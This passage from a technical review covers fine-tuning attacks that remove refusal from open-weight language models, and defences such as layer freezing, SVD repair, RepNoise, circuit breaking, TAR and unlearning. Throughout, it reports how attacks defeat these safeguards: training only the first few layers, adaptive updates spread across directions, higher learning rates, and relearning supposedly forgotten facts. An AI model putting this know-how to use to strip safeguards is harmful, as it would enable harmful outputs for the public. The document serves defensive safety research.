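Another option is to train one probe on many fine-tuned copies from the start, as Youstra and colleagues did. Their probe was at least 99.6% accurate on three kinds of harmless fine-tune not included in its training. They did not compare it directly with a probe trained only on the original model, so it is unclear how much the extra copies helped. A host could also run the original model on each prompt and probe that instead. Fine-tuning could not change those scores, but the host would have to process each prompt a second time, and the original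 model might not understand a code that an attacker had taught the fine-tuned copy.

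## Freezing or repairing the layers where refusal was found

A probe can flag harmful requests to a fine-tuned model, but it can't make the model refuse them. To preserve refusal, a provider could freeze the layers where researchers found it and train only the others on the customer's data. Or it could repair the model after fine-tuning. Freezing requires control of the training, and a repair lasts only until somebody retrains the model, so neither protects weights that anyone can download.

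### Freezing the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues, who located the safety layers in four chat models, proposed freezing those layers during fine-tuning. Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), blocks the gradient for every weight in the safety layers and trains the other layers as usual. In Llama-3-8B, it freezes layers 6 to 12 of 32. They report that SPPFT preserved much of the models' safety and matched the performance of full fine-tuning with less computation.

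That evidence mainly concerns customers who mean no harm. The first version of *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) discussed damage from ordinary data and from "non-malicious backdoor data", which trains a model to react to a trigger. Lee and colleagues describe the tests the same way. The published abstract refers more broadly to fine-tuning attacks, so the final version may cover more kinds of data. An attacker who knows which layers the provider froze and trains the others on harmful answers is a harder test.

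*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports that freezing the neurons most critical for safety did little to preserve refusal during fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. With 9.61% of the weights frozen, harmful requests succeeded 52 to 94% of the time, compared with 53 to 94% without freezing. Freezing worked only when it covered more than half the neurons and the fine-tuning used just ten examples.

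### Freezing up to the transition in six models

Lee and colleagues attacked six chat models by training LoRA adapters on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. For each model, they found the transition depth, where patching in the original model's activations begins to restore refusal. They then froze every layer up to roughly that depth and repeated the attack.

| Model | Transition after the smallest effective attack | Transition after 100 examples | Layers frozen |
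|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 (5 examples) | 0.53 | First 18 of 32 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.41 (25 examples) | 0.47 | First 16 of 32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.34 (25 examples) | 0.50 | First 17 of 32 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.38 (5 examples) | 0.53 | First 21 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.38 (10 examples) | 0.65 | First 32 of 48 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.68 (5 examples) | 0.81 | First 40 of 48 |

The table gives relative depths averaged over up to three runs. After 100 examples, they were fairly reproducible, with a standard deviation of 0.11 in Llama and about 0.05 or less in the other models.

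Freezing the lower layers did not preserve refusal. The original models refused 91 to 100% of the harmful test requests. After training on 100 harmful examples with those layers frozen, they refused 0 to 3%. Matched controls, with the same number of layers frozen at the other end of the model, refused 0 to 7%. Using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA on Llama made no difference.

The frozen layers did not always include the transition. It lay slightly above them in one of three OLMo-2-7B runs and in two of the three Yi runs used for comparison, so the result is clearer for the other four models. But fine-tuning still removed most refusals in both OLMo-2-7B and Yi when far more layers were frozen.

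Lee and colleagues also tested freezing the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published, using full fine-tuning as in SPPFT. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the four models refused 0 to 19% of harmful requests, compared with at least 93% before. Gemma-2B refused most often, at 12 to 19%, but a control that froze an equally wide band higher in the model gave 4 to 15%. Freezing the safety layers didn't do clearly better than the control in any of the four models. A provider therefore can't rely on SPPFT if customers may submit openly harmful data, though this doesn't contradict the original results on ordinary data.

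### Where the damage moves

On Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues froze progressively more layers, repeated the attack and located the transition again.

| Frozen layers | Layer of the transition in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Part of this shift is inevitable. The frozen layers are identical in the original and attacked models, so patching there changes nothing and the transition has to lie above them. But with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition moved about ten layers further than layer 18, the first unfrozen layer. Patching at layer 18, 21 or 24 restored almost no refusals, so the changes in layers 25 to 31 alone were enough to prevent refusal.

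Copying activations in the other direction, from the attacked model into the original Llama, supports this. Doing so at layer 28, 30 or 31 reduced refusal from 93–95% to zero. Activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 70–85%.

Llama is the extreme case, however. In the other five models, the new transition was two to nine layers above the frozen ones. It was only two layers above them in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, so the word "relocates" in the paper's title describes those two models much less well than it describes Llama.

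The attack also made larger changes to the unfrozen weights. Across the five freezes on Llama, the total update fell to as little as 55% of its size without freezing, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to as much as 157%.

### Leaving only a few layers trainable

A provider could respond by freezing nearly all of a model's layers. Lee and colleagues tested this by training only a few layers at one end of each model on the same 100 examples. Each cell below gives the refusal rate, followed by the share of replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated unsafe.

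| Model | Last four layers trained | First four layers trained | Only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% / 70–75% | 0–3% / 90–94% | 0–3% / 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–1% / 3–28% | 0–4% / 77–95% | 0–4% / 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% / 0–2% | 16–30% / 60–74% | 7–10% / 0–3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% / 4–12% | 5–14% / 50–84% | 66–73% / 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% / 1–3% | 1–3% / 78–94% | 90–96% / 0% |

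In Yi-1.5-9B, training only four layers at either end also removed most refusals, and training only the last layer left a refusal rate of 6 to 11%.

Fine-tuning only the first four layers was enough for a harmful attack on every model. This is a problem for SPPFT, because its frozen bands start at layer 6 or later and leave those four layers trainable.

Training only the last layers usually removed the words of refusal but often didn't produce harmful answers. This was clearest in Qwen, which refused at most 3% of requests after its last four layers were trained, yet Llama Guard rated at most 2% of its replies unsafe. Freezing everything except the last few layers could therefore reduce harm. The benefit was smaller in Llama, where 45 to 75% of replies were still unsafe, compared with 93 to 98% after an unrestricted attack. Zhao and colleagues' maths experiments suggest that such a freeze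 would also limit what customers could teach the model.

The OLMo models are a partial exception because refusal itself survived. OLMo-2-13B still refused 90 to 96% of requests when only its last layer was trainable, compared with 58 to 96% when only its first was. With two trainable layers, it refused 71 to 78% if they were the last two and 1 to 3% if they were the first two, so which layers were frozen mattered as well as how many. The cause is unclear. In OLMo-2-13B, a single direction carried at least 89% of the refusal that patching restored, compared with 0 to 39% in Llama and Yi, but this comes from one OLMo run and doesn't explain why changes to late layers have so little effect. The attacks also never used more than 100 examples, so an attack with more might still succeed.

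### Why refusal can return at one layer and break at many

Patching and freezing test different things. Divide a model at the transition, and call its original lower layers L and its original upper layers U. An unrestricted attack changes them to L′ and U′. For a harmful request x, a successful patch shows that

$$U'(L(x)) \text{ is a refusal.}$$

A freeze fails if training can find any other set of upper layers, U″, for which

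$$U''(L(x)) \text{ is a harmful answer.}$$

The patch tests only U′, which came from an attack that could also change the lower layers. Changes to those layers had already stopped the refusals, so training put little pressure on the upper layers to override an intact refusal signal. When the provider freezes the lower layers, training acts only on the upper ones. This produces a different U″ that gives a harmful answer even when it receives the original model's state. A successful patch on U′ doesn't rule this out.

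Refusal also depends on a chain of computations, and breaking any part of the chain can remove it. When Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a chosen layer onward in the original models, refusal disappeared whichever layer they started from, even when they changed only the final layer. The signal therefore has to persist until the model produces its output. A patch restores refusal by supplying the combined result of all the earlier layers, whereas an attack has to disrupt only one later step. Training the first few layers also breaks the chain, because it distorts the input to every frozen layer above them.

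*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* supports another explanation, in which fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen neurons. Lee and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Patching shows where clean activations can still restore refusal, but not whether training overrode the refusal signal or bypassed it.

### When freezing helps

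Freezing can work well against a small number of harmful examples. The table gives refusal rates after weaker attacks, with the same layers frozen as before.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freezing | Lower layers frozen | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

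The controls show that the position of the frozen layers mattered in Llama and OLMo-2-7B. In Llama, the protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. The experiments don't support a position effect in the other two models. In Yi, the control worked almost as well, and in OLMo-2-13B, attacks this small failed even without freezing.

A provider is more likely to see a few harmful examples mixed into otherwise useful data. Lee and colleagues tested such a mix on Llama, using 100 training examples in total.

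| Harmful share | Refusal, no freezing | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, matched control | Unsafe, no freezing | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5%, freezing preserved most refusals, and the model still learned its task. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 without freezing.

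The 5% figure could mislead a provider with larger datasets, because 5% of 100 examples is only five harmful examples, while 5% of 10,000 is 500. Lee and colleagues did not vary dataset size, so they can't say whether the protection depends on the share of harmful examples or on their number. The results for purely harmful data suggest that the number matters, at least in part.

Even when freezing failed to preserve refusal, it made the replies less harmful. After the attacks with 100 purely harmful examples, it reduced the share of replies rated unsafe in all six models. The effect was smallest in Llama, where the rate fell from 94–98% to 89–92%, and largest in OLMo-2-13B, where it fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. The matched control had little effect except in Qwen.

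These replies were mostly fluent. Across the six models, the share of replies that contained no recognised refusal phrase but still counted as safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of those included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, Llama restated the request and called it illegal. A test that only counts refusal phrases would miss this benefit. But in every model except OLMo-2-13B, about half or more of the replies were still unsafe, which is too many for the freeze to be the only safeguard.

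### Removing the largest directions of an update

If refusal has already gone, a provider that kept the original weights can compute the exact change to each weight matrix without seeing the customer's data. Singular value decomposition splits that change into directions ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$$

Each term is a rank-one change of size σ. In Lee and colleagues' short harmful fine-tunes of Llama, the two largest terms made up nearly 70% of the update's squared size. Subtracting them from every changed matrix might therefore remove most of the damage while keeping some of what the customer wanted.

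After short attacks that changed only the attention weights, removing the top two directions restored refusal to between 76 and 100% in Llama, and to 100% in Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen. The repaired models rarely refused harmless requests. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 26%, but random directions contain much less of the update, so this control doesn't show that the top two matter for any reason other than their size.

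The repair worked less well when the attack also changed the MLP weights and training ran longer. The table shows Llama's average refusal rates after 100 harmful examples and removal of the top two directions.

| Passes through the training data | Refusal after repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 8 | 34% |

None of these attacks was designed to defeat the repair. When an adaptive attack spread the update across more directions, refusal stayed at 0% after the repair, and 94 to 98% of replies were unsafe.

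The provider also gets little warning when the repair fails. Lee and colleagues built a detector that measures how evenly an update is spread over its directions, and set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes. It flagged all three attacks that deliberately spread the update, but missed the other 11 attacks for which the repair failed, ten of which were ordinary fine-tunes.

Removing more directions can help. In nine fine-tunes on mixed data, removing four restored refusal to 98–100%. But the researchers could not tell from the sizes of the directions how many they needed to remove. The repair can also undo useful training. Even when they removed only as many as needed to restore refusal, the model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting reference answers but only 28% of its improvement in how closely its own answers matched them.

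They also tested a repair modelled on Safe LoRA, which restricts an update to directions in which safety training had changed the base model. At its strongest setting, the repair restored refusal to between 80 and 96% after ordinary attacks on Llama, compared with 28 to 78% for shrinking the update to the same size. It also worked against the two attacks designed to defeat top-two removal, but shrinking worked just as well there, and neither attack was designed to defeat this repair. The repair left only 8 to 17% of the update's original size, so it may remove much of the customer's training along with the damage.

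### Retraining two layers after an attack

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, use layer locations to decide where to retrain refusal. Before any fine-tuning, they run a version of Li, Yao and colleagues' over-rejection test, scaling one layer's weights up and down by 10% and by 20% and counting how many harmless prompts the model refuses. A layer's score is

$$\kappa_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^{+}(\alpha) - c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

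where c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers of refusals after scaling up and down by α. A positive score means that strengthening the layer increases refusal, and a negative one means that it reduces refusal. Most layers score near zero.

After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider trains a LoRA addition on only the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe replies. The system switches the addition on only when a prompt's activations at the highest-scoring layer are closer on average to those for known harmful prompts than to those for known harmless ones.

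When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short texts, with harmful data making up as much as 20% of the training set, the method reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 11.54% to 0.08%. Task accuracy barely changed, from 92.39% to 92.32%. With 10% harmful data, unsafe replies fell from 5.4% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B, from 3.2% to 0.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 49.4% to 0.1% in Mistral-7B.

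Except for Mistral, the models had only mild damage before the repair. Lee and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3.1-8B used a learning rate 20 times higher and made more than 90% of replies unsafe, according to the same version of Llama Guard but on different test prompts. Zhang and colleagues' figures therefore don't show that two layers could repair that much damage. Accuracy on sentiment questions is also an easy test of the switch, because these questions look nothing like harmful requests and the switch normally keeps the addition off for them.

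The switch relies on activations still separating harmful from harmless prompts after the attack, and Lee and colleagues' probe results make this plausible. Zhang and colleagues compute their reference activations on the repaired model, so the comparison doesn't depend on a threshold set before the fine-tuning. However, the attacks in their main tests mixed harmful examples into the training data and were not designed to fool the switch.

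Retraining two layers can restore refusal, while freezing 18 failed to protect it. Both results show how much a small part of the model can change the output. After a provider repairs a model this way, anyone who can retrain it could probably remove refusal again by changing a few layers.

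## Building a defence through many layers

Neither freezing nor repair helps once a model's weights are public, because an attacker can train every layer. Several groups have therefore tried to change a model at many depths before release, so that less remains for fine-tuning to build on.

### What a late-layer defence leaves behind

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built an extreme example of a shallow defence. They taught a model invented names and birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze that half and trained the second half to forget some of the birthdays while remembering others. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, close to the 31% a model could reach without learning them. But when they retrained the model on some of the forgotten birthdays, its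 accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays rose to 83%.

The first half of the model still stored the birthdays, so the later layers only had to start passing them on again. Nobody knows as precisely where a real model stores its knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes later layers, so a defence trained that way could easily leave the knowledge intact in the earlier ones.

### The three terms of Representation Noising

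Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed a defence that acts on every layer. Their method, RepNoise, uses 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. It trains the model to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{safe}} \;-\; \alpha \log\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell^{\,l}_{\text{harm}}\Big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell^{\,l}_{\text{noise}}$$

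where L is the number of layers, and α and β set the strength of the second and third terms.

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on safe text. Keeping it low preserves the model's normal behaviour.

The second term has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on harmful answers and makes them less probable. RepNoise applies this term at every layer by feeding the layer's activations straight into the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and computing the loss on the harmful answer. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating the others as the loss grows.

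The third term pushes the activations for harmful answers towards random noise. At each layer, it measures how far their distribution is from random samples from a normal distribution. Rosati and colleagues apply it to the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream, because the stream changes little from one layer to the next. They leave out the question's tokens, which are the same for harmful and safe answers, so that the model can still process the questions it should refuse.

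The argument for adding noise comes from information theory. If X is the harmful text, Z the activations at some layer and Y the output, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the activations look like the same noise whatever the harmful text, later layers have nothing to work with. But this holds only while the layers below Z stay as they are, and an attacker can retrain those too.

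Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat, using a classifier that scores the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. Six attacks, each with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Every part of the method seemed necessary. After the strongest attack, the score was 0.12 with the full method, 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the harm term. Computing the harm term only at the output, instead of at every layer, gave a score of 0.65.

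### Which layers the defence has to change

To test whether depth matters, Rosati and colleagues froze some of the 32 layers while training the defence, then attacked the model with every layer trainable. In the freezing experiments on refusal, by contrast, the frozen layers stayed frozen during the attack.

The table gives the harmfulness score after each attack. The percentage is the share of the full defence's effect that remained:

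$$\frac{\text{score with no defence} - \text{score}}{\text{score with no defence} - \text{score with full defence}}$$

With layers 10 to 20 frozen, for example, the first attack gives (0.47 − 0.13) / (0.47 − 0.08), or 87%.

| Layers frozen while training the defence | 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 1,000 examples, double the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
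| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None (full defence) | 0.08 (100%) | 0.12 (100%) | 0.10 (100%) |
| 20–31 | 0.10 (95%) | 0.13 (98%) | 0.10 (100%) |
| Last layer only | 0.08 (100%) | 0.67 (11%) | 0.09 (102%) |
| 10–20 | 0.13 (87%) | 0.55 (31%) | 0.56 (27%) |
| 0–10 | 0.73 (−67%) | 0.73 (2%) | 0.72 (2%) |

Only the early layers seem to matter under the weakest attack, but freezing the middle layers removes more than two thirds of the protection under the stronger attacks. Freezing the early layers, 0 to 10, removes essentially all of it, and under the weakest attack the model ends up more harmful than one with no defence. The three blocks contain 11 or 12 layers each, so the number of frozen layers can't explain the difference between them.

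However, each row comes from a single training run, and RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed. With a different seed, the full defence scored 0.75 after the strongest of the six main attacks instead of about 0.12. In the middle column, freezing only the last layer gives 0.67 but freezing twelve layers that include it gives 0.13, which makes little sense. The last column is the most trustworthy, since the full defence withstood that attack with all three seeds tried, scoring 0.09 to 0.12. Chance differences between runs are therefore unlikely to explain the scores of 0.56 and 0.72 there.

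### Why early layers need not store the harm

The freezing experiment is fairly good evidence that this defence has to change early layers. Early layers supply every later layer with its input, including the meanings of words and how they relate. If the defence leaves the early layers alone, the upper layers still receive a usable description of a harmful question, and an attacker can retrain them to answer it. Disrupting the early layers spoils that input wherever the harmful knowledge is stored, which explains the result more simply than assuming that the knowledge is in the early layers.

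The experiment also tests only whether the defence needs to change the early layers. Changing them probably isn't enough, because the defence trained with layers 10 to 20 frozen mostly failed against the stronger attacks, even though it could still change layers 0 to 9. Training the defence in the early layers alone would test this directly.

When Rosati and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful text, accuracy was very poor in the early layers and highest in the middle layers, so the probing evidence doesn't favour the early layers either.

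The probe results also cast doubt on whether RepNoise works by removing information about harm. In the version that resisted attacks best, average probe accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than in the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version, with a much larger β, lowered probe accuracy more clearly, but its harmfulness score after the strongest of the main attacks was 0.65. A probe could miss information that later layers can use, but probe accuracy still appears to be a poor guide to how well this defence will resist attacks.

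### Unfamiliar data and a wider search

RepNoise protects mainly against data that resembles its own training examples. It kept scores to at most 0.14 on five categories of harm that the researchers left out of the defence, but those categories came from the same dataset as the training examples. An attack with 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions raised the score to 0.74, while 100 examples from the original dataset left it at 0.06. Adding 230 examples from the new set to the defence brought the score down to 0.01. A developer could keep extending the defence in this way, but cannot know what data an attacker will choose.

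Rosati and colleagues also defeated RepNoise with familiar data, by using a higher learning rate or a second pass through the examples. Deeb and Roger then searched the training settings more widely. Their test starts with facts that are independent of one another, so that learning one is no help in guessing another. They retrain the model on four fifths of the supposedly forgotten facts and test it on the remaining fifth, much as Guo and colleagues did with athletes. They score the result as

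$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

In Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the unlearning did little damage to other abilities. Knowledge added by fine-tuning was easier to remove. With two of the methods, the recovery rate for invented birthdays was below 35%, roughly what guessing would give.

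They applied the same test to a RepNoise model provided by Rosati and colleagues. They divided the defence's own dataset into parts with little overlap, then retrained the model on some of them with many learning rates and training lengths. The best runs were as accurate on the remaining parts as the original model was after retraining. RepNoise had probably made successful settings harder to find without removing the knowledge. An attacker still needs some effort to find them, but a developer who tests only a few settings will overestimate how much.

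RepNoise lowered scores by at most two percentage points on seven standard benchmarks of ordinary ability, and the model could still learn five harmless tasks as well as before. But the model became more cautious. It fully answered 71% of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, down from 88%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened its safety slightly more than the original model's. After training on a general instruction dataset, its harm rating on a five-point scale rose from 1.16 to 2.13, compared with 1.02 to 1.68 without RepNoise.

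### Disturbed activations and simulated attacks

*Circuit breaking* also changes a model's internal activations. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful inputs point at right angles to the original ones, which should derail a harmful answer before the model writes it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that circuit breaking barely lowered Llama-3-8B's score for conversational ability, from 8.1 to 8.0 out of 10. The model resisted jailbreak prompts before any fine-tuning, but after five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model after the same attacks. Acting inside the model instead of at its output therefore doesn't make a defence durable by itself.

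*Latent adversarial training*, which Sheshadri and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, trains a model to behave well despite small changes to its activations that an optimiser has chosen to cause harmful output. A developer can do this at several layers, which reduces the reliance on any one of them. But fine-tuning can change the weights in ways that no small change to the activations resembles, so a model that withstands these activation changes still needs a separate test against fine-tuning.

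Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), trains against fine-tuning itself. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard, then repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous material for up to 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy now performs on that material.
3. Update the original model so that the same attack would have achieved less.
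4. In the same update, keep the model's predictions and residual stream on ordinary text close to what they were.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, TAR minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The choice of the first loss matters a great deal. When it simply maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about every token eventually blocked the attack at every simulated step.

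They tested TAR with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU, the comparison method, pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction.

| Subject | Hazardous questions, no defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, before and after adding TAR |
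|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This is much stronger protection than RMU gives, but it lowers scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The version for refusal was less successful. Jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, and conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR was also less reliable against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates.

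Tamirisa and colleagues let TAR's training change whichever weights make the simulated attacks fail, rather than choosing particular layers. Its success is therefore evidence that training against realistic attacks helps, but only indirect evidence for spreading a defence through many layers. TAR's weaknesses fit this interpretation, since they involve attacks unlike those simulated in training.

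### Removing private data from an intermediate layer

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how deeply unlearning removes private data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a collection of company emails, applied 19 unlearning methods and asked for people's personal details. Then they retrained each model by fine-tuning it on 50 samples, and asked again. With gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the private text, the model gave the right details 0.5% of the time before retraining and 54% afterwards. After similar retraining, a model that had not undergone unlearning gave the right details 61% of the time, and a model that had never been fine-tuned on the emails did so 13% of the time.

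Chen and colleagues call this *shallow forgetting*. They used CKA to compare each layer's activations before and after unlearning, and found that most methods changed only the layers near the output. With NPO, one of the better methods, similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28. RMU changed the activations more, and only 18 to 20% of the private details were recoverable. But it also reduced the model's score on ordinary questions about the news from 27.4 to 8.4.

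They therefore tried a gentler method, which pulls the activations back towards those of the base model from before the fine-tuning on emails. It does this at every layer from a starting layer $l_0$ to the last:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{l=l_0}^{L}\alpha_l\,\big\|h_l - h_l^{\text{base}}\big\|^2$$

The method uses only part of the private data, so the researchers measured recovery separately for the people it covered and for others.

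| Starting layer | Relative depth | Recovered, people covered | Recovered, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.57 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 34.1% | 30.4% |
| 24 | 0.86 | 49.1% | 48.2% |

Starting at layer 20 worked best and left the news score at 27.7. Starting later presumably leaves private data in the layers below. Starting earlier also did worse, which is harder to explain because that version covers all the same layers and four more. Chen and colleagues observed that the activations drifted back towards their old values in later layers, but this doesn't fully explain the result. At least in this model, covering more layers did not always produce more thorough forgetting.

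Three starting points in one small model are too few to treat layer 20, or a relative depth of 0.71, as a general rule. Layer 20 is also far above the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues edited to remove facts, which may be one reason recovery stayed well above 13%. The method needs a copy of the model from before it saw the private data, which a developer won't have if the data came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that pretraining data is also harder to remove.

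Unlearning may be superficial for reasons other than layer depth. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that common unlearning methods mostly add activity that suppresses a fact and leave much of the activity that promotes it. This could happen at any layer, so a defence spread through the whole model might still only hide what it was meant to remove. The researchers added a penalty on new suppression to one standard method, used it on Llama-3.2-3B, and then retrained the model on a tenth of the forgotten facts. The model recovered 15% of the others, compared with 48% without the penalty. Its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep was 85%, down from 89% before unlearning.

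### A single constraint at the output

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, took the opposite approach and defended one point at the end of the stack. Their method is for a provider that runs fine-tuning for customers. Before training, the provider gives the original model K harmful prompts and saves the final hidden state for each one, meaning the residual stream after the last layer at the prompt's last token. During training, it adds a penalty whenever those states move:

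$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{original}}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the method with eight such prompts kept Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful replies to 5.7%, averaged over four tasks, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Task performance was essentially the same (78.2 and 78.1). Even a single prompt reduced harmful replies to about 6% on the task where it was tested, probably because the final states for different harmful requests lie close together.

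The same penalty worked badly at layers other than the last. When Lu and colleagues applied it at layer 2, 76.8% of replies were harmful, compared with 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at the last layer. As with Lee and colleagues' frozen layers, training can get around the penalty by changing the layers above it. Only the output matrix is above the last layer, and it stays fixed.

Limiting the total change to a model's weights is no substitute for choosing the right point. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to the original. Harmful replies rose from 8% at step 60 to 73% at step 600, although the distance from the original weights hardly changed (0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600). Training had moved the model to a different set of weights at about the same distance.

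This defence is weak in token depth because its penalty covers only the state that produces the first token of a reply. Qi and colleagues' prefilling experiments showed that a refusal confined to the opening can offer little protection. Lu and colleagues note that their method does not directly address jailbreaks of the finished model.

A single late constraint can work even though RepNoise has to change early layers, because the two methods defend against different attackers. Lu and colleagues' provider enforces the penalty at every training step, so it can leave the rest of the model free to change. RepNoise has to withstand attackers who have downloaded the weights and can train without such a penalty.

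## Testing a claim of tamper resistance

A reviewer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much training it takes to undo the model's safeguard, and which kinds of training anyone has tried. A safeguard described as "deep" may not be durable. RepNoise changed the model at every layer, yet it failed when other researchers searched more widely for training settings that would undo it.

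### Recovery time

Recovery time is the number of training updates an attacker needs to bring back the behaviour that a safeguard should prevent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it for a model with weights θ, an attack A and a loss threshold ε:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

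Here $\theta_t$ is the model after t updates, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss on the attacker's data, and the average is over the random choices in the attack. The threshold can be an accuracy instead of a loss. If the model never reaches the threshold, the recovery time is infinite.

An attack specifies which weights to train, the learning rate, the update rule and how to sample the data. When several attacks are allowed, the recovery time is that of the fastest, so allowing another attack may shorten it but can't lengthen it. Testing a single attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of updates an attacker needs.

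The learning rate alone can greatly change the result. Rosati and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of a frozen Pythia-160M to sort news articles, varying a scale factor that has the same effect as changing the learning rate. At the highest rate, the median run passed 70% accuracy after one update. At 1/2,500 of that rate, the median run took 306 updates, and at still lower rates no run passed 70% within the limit of 500 updates. A reviewer who saw only the slowest runs would wrongly conclude that the model resists training.

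### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks, each prompted by a failure in their own experiments.

**A test should include an attacker who knows the defence.** Freezing the layers where refusal was found and removing the two largest directions of an update both worked in some tests, but each left a refusal rate of about 0% against an attacker who knew the defence. Hossain and colleagues, citing Casper and colleagues, note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas the best defences last only several hundred when outside teams attack them.

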